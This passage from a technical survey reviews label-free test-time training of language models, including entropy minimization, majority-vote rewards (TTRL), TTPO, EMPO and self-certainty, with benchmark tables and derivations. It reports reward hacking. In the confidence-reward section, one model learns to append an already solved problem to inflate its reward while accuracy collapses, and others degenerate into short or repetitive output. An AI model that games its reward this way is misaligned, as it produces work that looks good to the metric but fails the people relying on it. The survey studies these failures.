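| Noisy questions, synthetic | 65.6 | 52.9 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| Noisy questions, real | 64.2 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| New languages, XQuAD | 63.2 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| New languages, MLQA | 53.9 | 52.7 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| New domains, five datasets | 46.2 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

Pseudo-labels helped more with corrupted text than with other shifts, though the gap was smaller than in vision. They removed 17% and 14% of the errors on the two sets of noisy questions, 7% on new domains and less than 3% on new languages. The gain was nearly the same for real noise as for synthetic noise, so whether a distortion is artificial seems to matter little.

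Gains varied widely across the new domains. Pseudo-labels added 11.7 points on SearchQA, whose passages come from a search engine, and 6.5 on NaturalQA, but less than one point on each of the other three datasets. The gain on SearchQA, a natural shift, was larger than the gain on either set of noisy questions.

Tent showed the opposite pattern, with large losses on noisy questions and a gain on new domains. This pattern is probably due to instability rather than a property of text, since on the smaller XLM-R model Tent gained 1.4 and 1.7 points on noisy questions and 0.3 on new domains. Pseudo-labels were also fragile. They cut accuracy on SearchQA from 32.9% to 18.3% when Ye and colleagues started from a model they had trained to be more robust.

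These results come from older models. XLM-R selects positions in a passage rather than generating text, which makes it closer to an image classifier than to today's language models.

### Entropy over a sequence of tokens

Errors can build up as a language model generates text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes the rise in entropy over a long generation to this accumulation.

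When entropy is computed over whole outputs, the formula sums over every possible output instead of every class. There are too many outputs to list, so researchers often generate one answer by picking the most probable token at each step, then lower the entropy at every position in that answer. This ignores how changing an early token affects the probabilities of later tokens.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After B the rest of the output is certain, while after A the next token is an even split between two options. The three complete outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the one that starts with B is the most probable. Sharpening the first token on its own favors A. Lowering the entropy of the whole output favors B, because A leads to another uncertain choice. If p is the probability of A, the derivative of the total entropy is

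dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) + log 2,

which is −0.41 + 0.69 = 0.28 at p = 0.6. Gradient descent therefore lowers p.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive the general version. If π(y) is the probability of a sampled output y, and h(y) is the sum of the token entropies along it, then the gradient of the total entropy H is

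∇H = E[h(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇h(y)].

The first term makes outputs that involve uncertain choices less likely, and the second sharpens the distribution at each token. In the example, these terms are 0.69 and −0.41. The usual shortcut keeps only the second term, and some reinforcement learning methods keep only the first.

### Noise, accents and languages in speech recognition

Huang and colleagues tested the full objective on Whisper-base, a speech recognizer that writes transcripts token by token. For each recording, they ran ten steps, each time sampling 16 transcripts and updating the model's normalization parameters. They then transcribed the recording and reset the model. They chose the settings on separate recordings and used them for every test.

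For the last column of the table, the training transcripts come from beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial transcripts in parallel.

| Word error rate (%) | Unadapted | Shortcut | Full objective | Full objective, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, ten kinds | 22.5 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Non-native accents, six kinds | 19.4 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 16.2 |
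| Languages other than English, seven | 24.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

With random sampling, the full objective reduced errors by 8% under added noise, 12% for accents and 2% for other languages. The accents belong to real speakers, so the method helped more with this natural shift than with artificial corruption. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains on other languages were small because the shift was smaller, although the error rate before adaptation was highest there. Another possibility is that accents change the sound of words the model can already transcribe well, while less familiar languages require knowledge it did not learn in training. This would also fit the small gains on new languages in question answering.

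Part of the improvement requires no training. Huang and colleagues also ran beam search on the unadapted model in six conditions. In five, it achieved between 39% and 63% of the gain from adaptation with beam search, and in the sixth, Polish, it did better than adaptation. Better transcripts were already among the model's more probable outputs, but choosing one token at a time missed them. Sharpening is supposed to bring out this kind of "hidden knowledge".

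The shortcut can also help a larger model that follows spoken and written instructions. In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Phi-4-Multimodal, which has 5.6 billion parameters, and reset the model after every five recordings. The best settings tested reduced the word error rate from 5.8% to 5.0% under added noise, and from 32.7% to 26.3% with reverberation. Accuracy on questions about audio clips rose by only 0.7 and 0.8 points. The paper did not test the method on natural shifts.

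Searches for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tested one label-free method on a generative language model with both distorted written text and text from new domains. Such an experiment would be useful because typing errors still make recent models less accurate. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), heavy typos reduced the accuracy of Qwen models on multilingual math problems from about 40% to about 27%.

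There is also reason to expect smaller gains than in vision, even on corrupted inputs. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures how corruption changes the image features inside three language models that accept images. When the features are averaged over each image, as for a classifier, most of the change is a shift common to all images, which a single correction could remove. But the language model reads the features of each part of the image separately. Most of the change in these separate features is specific to both the image and the position, so a common correction does not remove it.

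### When updates accumulate

The speech experiments avoided drift by resetting the model. In *One Rollout Is All You Get*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation without resets. They used Qwen3-VL-8B as an agent that operates websites from screenshots, and lowered its token entropy after each task. Each run went through the same set of tasks three times.

On VisualWebArena, the frozen agent completed an average of 61 out of 411 attempts, while the three adapted runs completed 23, 36 and 34. In the third pass, between 76 and 117 of the 137 attempts ended at the first step, with the agent giving an answer or declaring the task complete. On WebArena, a similar benchmark, the adapted runs completed 66, 58 and 70 of 324 attempts, compared with 65 for the frozen agent. Entropy fell from about 0.11 to about 0.015 in all six runs, so it could not have been used to tell which runs had collapsed.

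Training a model to predict its own text, a form of pseudo-labeling, can also make it worse. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, had Qwen3-4B generate a long stream of text and train on each piece as it went. Keeping these updates, rather than discarding them, raised the model's average loss per token on human-written text by 1.23. Training on human-written text in the same way lowered that loss by 0.17.

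In experiments on a much smaller model, over 98% of the damage disappeared when a frozen copy generated the training text, so most of the harm came from the updated model writing its own next training example. Resetting the model after every eight pieces of text reduced the damage from 3.01 to 0.18, but kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text.

### Training on the prompt instead of the answer

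A prompt is text that the model did not write, so training on it avoids this feedback. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that entropy minimization neglects the dependence between tokens, and propose minimizing the perplexity of the prompt instead. For a prompt of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens)),

which is low when the model assigns high probability to each token that actually comes next. This is label-free, but it doesn't assume that confident answers are correct. It assumes that learning to predict questions in a subject also helps with answering them.

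Training on a prompt helps the model answer it when the gradients for the prompt and the correct answer point in broadly the same direction. Let g_x be the gradient of the prompt's log probability and g_y the gradient of the correct answer's log probability given the prompt. A small training step of size η on the prompt changes the answer's log probability by about η g_x · g_y. Hu and colleagues used known answers to check the sign of this product on 400 batches of questions from specialist subjects, and it was non-negative in 98.75% of them.

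They compared their method with Tent and two related methods on new domains, general instructions and reasoning problems. In this table, the scores for the first four datasets measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the score for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is accuracy.

| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Unadapted | Tent | Prompt perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 24.5 | 7.8 | 32.1 |
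| Medicine | 12.7 | 1.1 | 23.7 |
| Finance | 23.3 | 3.7 | 32.4 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 36.7 | 0.4 | 37.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.1 | 75.8 | 80.7 |

Tent made open-ended answers much worse but barely changed GSM8K scores. Training on prompts raised GSM8K scores by 13.4 points for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The gains on specialist subjects are hard to interpret because word overlap can rise when a model adopts the style of the reference answers without knowing more. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that perplexity can likewise fall because a model picks up the topic or memorizes nearby patterns, and argues that claims of learning during use need evidence from behavior.

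### Adapting to one prompt at a time

*SLOT* (2025) applies the same objective to a single prompt. The method adds one vector, δ, to the model's final hidden features, which a matrix W then converts into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ.

The method starts from δ = 0, takes three gradient steps to make the prompt more probable, keeps δ fixed while the model writes its answer, and then discards δ. Since Wδ is the same at every position, it can only make particular tokens more or less likely throughout the answer.

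On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5% to 66.2%. The model also became better at following the required answer format, so the gain doesn't come only from better arithmetic. The vector made words such as "reasoning" and "think" more likely and the end-of-text token less likely. In the published examples, the original model introduced a calculation but gave an answer without doing it, while the adapted model worked through the steps.

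On harder tests, the average gain across twelve models ranged from 0.5 points on the 500 problems of Math500 to 2.9 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 6.4 on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 6.4 points is about two more correct answers per model. One small model scored 26.7% on AIME without adaptation and between 23.3% and 33.3% with it, depending on whether it was adapted for one gradient step or as many as five.

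Updates deeper in the network can do more but are riskier. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) trained small add-on matrices in the attention layers on each prompt and reset them afterward. With a fixed learning rate, one step barely changed the loss of Llama3.3-70B-Instruct on the correct answers (from 2.21 to 2.19), but a second step raised it to 5.85, and by the fifth it had reached 11.50.

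To prevent this, Xu and colleagues used a small network to choose a separate learning rate for each layer and step. The loss then fell to 1.66 after one step and stayed near that level. Gains in word overlap were most consistent on news summaries and reading comprehension, where the prompt contains most of the information needed for the answer. On open questions without a passage, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 0.132 to 0.171 after five steps, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 0.277 to 0.251.

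The update on each prompt uses no correct answers, but Xu and colleagues trained the network that sets the learning rates on about 30,000 examples with correct answers for each combination of model and dataset. The method as a whole is therefore not label-free.

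## Majority votes as rewards for mathematical reasoning

Most mathematics problems have a short final answer, so a program can check, without a reference answer, whether two solutions agree. The share of solutions that agree can then replace token entropy as the measure of confidence.

### From voting to training

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency as a way to answer questions without further training. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single solution and 74.4% with a vote over 40, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Voting can work even if most solutions are wrong, because a right answer with 30% of the samples still wins when the other 70% are spread across many different answers. But generating 40 solutions takes far more computation than generating one. The 2022 paper suggested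 that future work could fine-tune a model on the solutions selected by voting, to make its single attempts more accurate.

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) took this step. The method samples several solutions to each unlabeled question, keeps all those that reach the majority answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. It makes no use of the other solutions. Self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO, 2024) does use some of them. *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes how ScPO pairs solutions that reach the most common answer with solutions that reach the least common one, and trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization. For each pair, that method minimizes

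−log σ(τ(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected solutions relative to a reference model, τ is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training therefore raises the probability of the majority solution relative to the other one.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, takes a new vote at every step, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model changes.

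### The TTRL procedure

TTRL usually trains on the test problems themselves, without their answers. It repeats these steps:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each problem from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution.
3. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
4. Keep 32 of the solutions, and give a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
5. Update the model so that the rewarded solutions become more likely.
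6. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

For the update, Zuo and colleagues mainly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution with the others for the same problem. A solution with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − r̄)/s,

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of solutions with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones. If a fraction m of the group matches the pseudo-label, then r̄ = m and s = √(m(1 − m)). Matching solutions have an advantage of √((1 − m)/m), and all others have −√(m/(1 − m)). The advantages in a group add up to zero. If every solution has the same reward, they are all zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

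### Results on three benchmarks

AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC has 83, all from American mathematics competitions. MATH-500 covers five levels of difficulty. Zuo and colleagues trained on each set separately, making 80 passes over AIME, 30 over AMC and 10 over MATH-500.

They report two sets of results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. The main results in the June 2025 version of the paper are averages over 16 solutions per problem, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The NeurIPS conference slides show results that the paper's appendix attributes to greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and produces one solution. The baselines for the greedy results come from another group's paper.

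| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-sample average, before | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 |
| 16-sample average, after TTRL | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 |
| Greedy decoding, before | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 |
| Greedy decoding, after TTRL | 43.3 | 67.5 | 84.2 |

With greedy decoding, the number of AIME problems solved rose from 5 to 13. The code repository, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), reports three more runs, which solved 13, 13 and 14.

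Larger and newer models also improved. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 7.9% to 24.0% on AIME, and Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode off, rose from 26.9% to 46.7%. The gain depends on the model family, and Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 4.6% to 10.0%.

TTRL trains on the problems it is later tested on, but two results suggest that the model does more than memorize its vote winners. Training on any one of the benchmarks also improved accuracy on the others, and the final accuracy was higher than that of the original model's majority votes. On MATH-500, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a majority-vote accuracy of 66.4% with 64 samples. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately could not have raised single-sample accuracy much above that. After TTRL, single-sample accuracy was more than 80%, close to what Zuo and colleagues got by training on the same problems with the true answers.

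### Problem difficulty and failure conditions

To see how difficulty affects the gains, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level of MATH-500 separately.

| MATH-500 level | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before (%) | 25.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 22.3 |
| Accuracy after (%) | 71.2 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| Tokens per solution before | 2,339 | 2,125 | 2,121 | 1,775 | 1,751 |
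| Tokens per solution after | 624 | 614 | 672 | 784 | 985 |

The gain falls from 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL fails when a model knows too little about the kind of problem it is training on.

In the "before" rows, however, the model did worse on level 1, the easiest, than on levels 2 to 4, and its level 1 solutions were the longest, which difficulty can't explain. The model probably often rambled or reached the limit of 3,072 tokens per solution before it gave an answer. Like image noise, this sort of fault is common to all the problems, so correcting it on one should help on others. Some of TTRL's largest gains may therefore have little to do with mathematical ability.

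The other cause of failure was unsuitable training settings. In two failed runs on AIME 2024, one with a poorly chosen temperature and one with a poorly chosen batch size, the model's entropy stayed high throughout. Zuo and colleagues found that small, difficult datasets needed more passes, and that a sampling temperature of 1.0 let the model explore more than 0.6 did. They also list collapse among the risks that TTRL shares with other reinforcement learning methods.

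### How a wrong label can give accurate rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit": when the majority answer is wrong, any other wrong answer still differs from it and so correctly receives no reward.

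Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem and all of them are wrong. Three give the answer 12, and no other answer appears more than twice. The pseudo-label is 12, so those three solutions wrongly get a reward. The other seven get 0, as they would if we knew the true answer. Reward accuracy is therefore 70%, although the label is wrong.

When the pseudo-label is wrong, the reward is wrong for every solution that matches it and for every correct solution. If these make up fractions m and c of the samples, reward accuracy is 1 − m − c.

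| Solutions with the leading wrong answer | Correct solutions | Other wrong solutions | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 70% |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The protection depends on wrong answers being scattered, and it weakens as more of them agree. Training can make them agree, because each update on the problem favors the most common answer, so a model that starts in the first row can move to the third.

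The loss is more serious when some solutions are correct, because a wrong majority vote penalizes them. In the last row, which has the same proportions as question 2 in the earlier two-question example, the true answer would give each of the three correct solutions an advantage of +1.53, but the vote gives each −0.82.

The measurements on AIME fit this account. For the original model, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. Labels were wrong on 63% of problems, and rewards were wrong on 8% of solutions. So on the problems with wrong labels, only about 13% of solutions gave either the most common answer or the correct one. During training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

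Majority voting offers less protection against rewarding wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, because wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only a few options. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, TTRL changed the accuracy of six models by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, much less than on mathematics. The models' lack of scientific knowledge could also explain the smaller changes.

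I would not read too much into the 92%, and neither should a reader comparing methods by this measure.

Only about 13% of the original model's solutions were correct, so a rule that gave every solution a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. GRPO also uses rewards only relative to one another. In the example with ten wrong solutions, true rewards would all be 0 and the problem would have no effect on the model. Under the vote, the three solutions that answer 12 each have an advantage of +1.53 and the other seven each have −0.65. The positive and negative totals are equal in size, and there would be no update without the three wrong rewards. Rewards can therefore be highly accurate on a problem while the update favors a wrong answer.

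In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. Most of the reward noise came from answers with medium agreement, and comparing rewards within a group could amplify it.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Interactions between problems may better explain TTRL's success. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) computed the updates that the same solutions would produce under majority votes and under true answers. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own gradient, and the rest came from other problems in the batch.

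Suppose that each problem in a batch of B contributes a component of length g in a shared, useful direction, and that a fraction ε of the problems have wrong labels, each adding an error of length e. The useful components add up to gB. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only like a random walk, to about e√(εB). The ratio of error to signal is then

(e/g)√(ε/B),

which halves when the batch becomes four times as large. If the errors share a direction, they add up to eεB, and a larger batch doesn't help.

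Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from majority votes were almost unrelated across problems. On five models, after correction for sampling noise, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the expected update from true answers, within the margin of error. When they deliberately flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the update's direction did not change. But flipping 20% by a common rule, which targeted long correct solutions and short incorrect ones, reduced the cosine between the corrupted and true updates from 1 to 0.29.

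In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from votes was still expected to raise accuracy on 82% of them. Press and colleagues found the same kind of effect when they adapted a classifier only to images it had misclassified. This effect explains how TTRL can exceed the original model's majority accuracy.

Training on true answers still worked better over a whole run. After 20 steps, it had raised majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes. Wilson and colleagues drew each batch of 256 problems from a pool of about 29,000. They warn that errors may accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly. TTRL, which makes 80 passes over 30 AIME problems, is an extreme case.

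### When the correct answer is in the minority

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai et al., 2026) followed individual problems through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems were solvable at first but lost accuracy, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The losses were concentrated in weaker models. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the average did not reveal these losses.

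Among the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer began winning the vote, the model rarely returned to the correct one.

Taking more samples does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error caused by having too few samples from the error that remains when the model's most probable answer is wrong. More samples reduce only the first kind. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote over five samples picks the right answer 32% of the time, but a vote over 65 does so only about 5% of the time.

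One response is to stop choosing the label by majority vote. Wu, Tan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* (ICML 2026) that correct solutions to hard problems are often in the minority. Their method, self-reflective TTRL, groups solutions by final answer, takes one from each group and shortens it to its main steps. The model then compares these candidates and picks the most plausible as the pseudo-label, so an answer that appears once can be chosen over one that appears thirty times.

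On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen3-8B's single-sample accuracy from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points above ordinary TTRL. The implied TTRL score of 46.7% matches the one Zuo and colleagues reported, but their baseline was lower, at 26.9%, so the compared runs may not have used identical settings. The method needs at least one correct candidate and a model that can recognize it. A model could plausibly do this where checking a solution is easier than finding one, but a misconception that makes a wrong answer popular could also make it look convincing.

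### Penalizing disagreement

Another response is to keep the vote but use it mainly to decide which solutions to discourage. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses the majority answer as a positive label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. In *TTPO*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further and use a different training method for each of the two groups of solutions.

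They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the problems of AIME 2026, where the majority answer was wrong about 85% of the time. Even then, about 79% of the solutions that disagreed with it were also wrong. Penalizing disagreement therefore usually penalizes a wrong solution, whether or not the majority is right. The penalty can still do real harm, because about one in five disagreeing solutions was correct.

Test-Time Policy Optimization (TTPO) gives disagreeing solutions the negative advantage that GRPO would give them, but applies it to only half of their tokens, favoring those where the model confidently wrote something improbable. Agreeing solutions get no reward. Instead, the model learns from a teacher, which is the original model in "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. The teacher sees the majority answer in its prompt. At each token of an agreeing solution, training reduces

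KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)),

where q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and the model in its ordinary mode give to each possible next token v.

The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2026 and two other recent competitions, HMMT 2026 and BRUMO 2025, with 12 solutions per problem and thinking mode on.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
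| TTRL | 40.2 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| TTPO | 45.2 | 61.1 | 65.3 |

TTPO beat TTRL by 2.3 to 5.0 points. Each method's score comes from its best-scoring saved version of the model, and picking that version requires the true answers.

Most of the gain seems to come from the teacher. Qwen3-1.7B started at 37.8% on AIME 2026. Learning from the teacher only on agreeing solutions raised accuracy to 46.7%, and penalties for disagreement added another 2.2 points. When Wang, Lu and colleagues instead used GRPO to reward agreeing solutions, accuracy was 37.2%, slightly below where it started. In a separate experiment with other training problems, hiding the majority answer from the teacher lowered accuracy on AIME 2026 only from 46.5% to 45.8%.

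TTPO did better on AIME 2026 with majority votes than with true answers. With true answers, few or none of the solutions to a hard problem counted as correct, so the teacher had little to work on and the penalties were close to zero. Majority votes still gave the teacher solutions to improve, even when the majority was wrong.

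## Entropy and token confidence as rewards

A majority vote requires final answers that a program can compare. Computer code and free-form explanations rarely have such answers, but a language model assigns probabilities to the tokens of any text it writes. In 2025, several groups began using these probabilities as rewards, without checking whether different solutions agree.

### Four measures of confidence

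Suppose a solution has T tokens. At position t, the model gives each possible token v a probability p_t(v) and then writes token y_t. With N as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, three common rewards are:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v) |
| Sequence log-probability | Σ_t log p_t(y_t) |
| Self-certainty | −(1/(TN)) Σ_t Σ_v log(N p_t(v)) |

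RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses negative token entropy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses sequence log-probability and a version of token entropy that is summed instead of averaged. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses self-certainty, which measures how far each p_t is from a uniform distribution.

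In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure confidence in meanings instead of tokens. Their method, Entropy-Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), samples G solutions and groups those whose final answers mean the same thing. It estimates the probability of a group c as its share of the samples, p(c) = |c|/G. The entropy of the meanings is −Σ p(c) log p(c), and each solution's reward is its group's share, p(c). Simple text rules group mathematical answers, and a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model groups free-form answers.

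EMPO works much like majority voting. If eight solutions split 4, 3 and 1 among three answers, their rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. After GRPO's rescaling, the advantages are +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32, compared with +1, −1 and −1 under a majority vote. EMPO therefore penalizes a popular runner-up, which may be the right answer, less than majority voting does. It also skips questions whose entropy is very high or very low, much as EATA and SAR skip uncertain images.

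### Raising the reward without better reasoning

Sequence log-probability favors short answers, because every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. Suppose a full solution has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, and a bare guess has 5 tokens, each with probability 0.5. Their log-probabilities are −10.3 and −3.5, so the guess gets the higher reward.

Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favors predictable repetition. If the 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.2 and the model adds 200 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.01, the average falls to 0.105, which nearly halves the penalty without any change in the reasoning.

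Self-certainty has a less obvious weakness. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so a model can raise it by making already unlikely tokens even less likely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a near tie can score higher than a clear preference:

| Token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

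Under EMPO, eight identical wrong answers earn the maximum reward, just as they do under a majority vote.

Some of these failures are easy to produce. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B with sequence log-probability, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy collapsed. When they divided the log-probability by length, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer answers and also became less accurate. With an entropy reward, the 1.5B model soon repeated the same character, whatever the prompt. Rewarding self-certainty improved both models in the same setup.

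Self-certainty could also be exploited when a frozen copy of the original model computed it. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current model prevented this in that experiment.

### Results against training with labels

Agarwal and colleagues tested three ways of lowering entropy. EM-FT samples one solution to each problem and directly lowers the entropy at each token, much as Tent does with images. EM-RL uses reinforcement learning, with either sequence log-probability or negative token entropy as the only reward. EM-INF adjusts the model's token probabilities during generation without changing the model itself.

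The entropy gradient that Huang, Yu and colleagues derived has two terms. EM-FT keeps only the term that sharpens each token's distribution, and EM-RL with token entropy keeps only the other. EM-RL with sequence log-probability follows the full gradient on average, because the total entropy is the average of −log π(y) and the extra term from differentiating log π(y) averages to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and another 7B model on 25,000 coding problems. The labeled baselines used the same problems with answers or checks on the output. They included RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The "answer share" row uses EMPO's mathematics reward without the filter.

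| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five math benchmarks | Average of two coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8 | 15.6 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with labels | 48.2 | 10.0 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO, with labels | 71.8 | 21.1 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO, with labels | 73.0 | 23.3 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | 67.2 | 14.4 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, sequence log-probability | 67.2 | 21.1 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
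| EM-RL, token entropy | 70.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Answer share | 73.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | – |

EM-RL with token entropy came within about a point of the best labeled method on both averages. EM-FT did nearly as well in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but hardly helped with coding. Sequence log-probability worked here even though it ruined Qwen2.5-3B's performance in the experiment by Zhao, Kang and colleagues, possibly because Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set, which normally requires correct answers, to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run.

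EM-INF adjusts the model's next-token scores directly, taking 5 to 15 gradient steps to lower their entropy. It stops at a minimum entropy so that some randomness remains. The gains were smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 40.5% to 42.0% on the five math benchmarks, while simply lowering the sampling temperature at uncertain tokens reached 43.3%.

On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 4.6% to 10.7% on the main problems, above the 9.2% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the gain is about four problems and the lead over GPT-4o is one. GPT-4o still led on the easier subproblems, 35.4% to 27.1%.

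Agarwal and colleagues also looked for cases where entropy minimization should fail. In one, the model reads a person's statements and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. Confidence is a poor guide here because the model's general assumptions about values may not fit the individual. Accuracy was 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% afterward. The other case was mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they consider weaker at reasoning. Entropy methods raised its average score by at most one point, while RLOO with labels raised it by six.

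EMPO also matched labeled training in mathematics. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with true answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, but GRPO with true answers reached 54.5%.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems and tested it on mathematics and code. In LiveCodeBench the model writes programs, and in CRUXEval-O it predicts the output of a given program.

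| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, true answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, majority votes | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor was slightly behind in mathematics but well ahead on code, which it had not trained on. Zhao, Kang and colleagues attribute the lead on code to the model's habit of explaining the solution before writing the program. Rewards for final answers don't directly encourage that habit, whereas self-certainty depends on every token.

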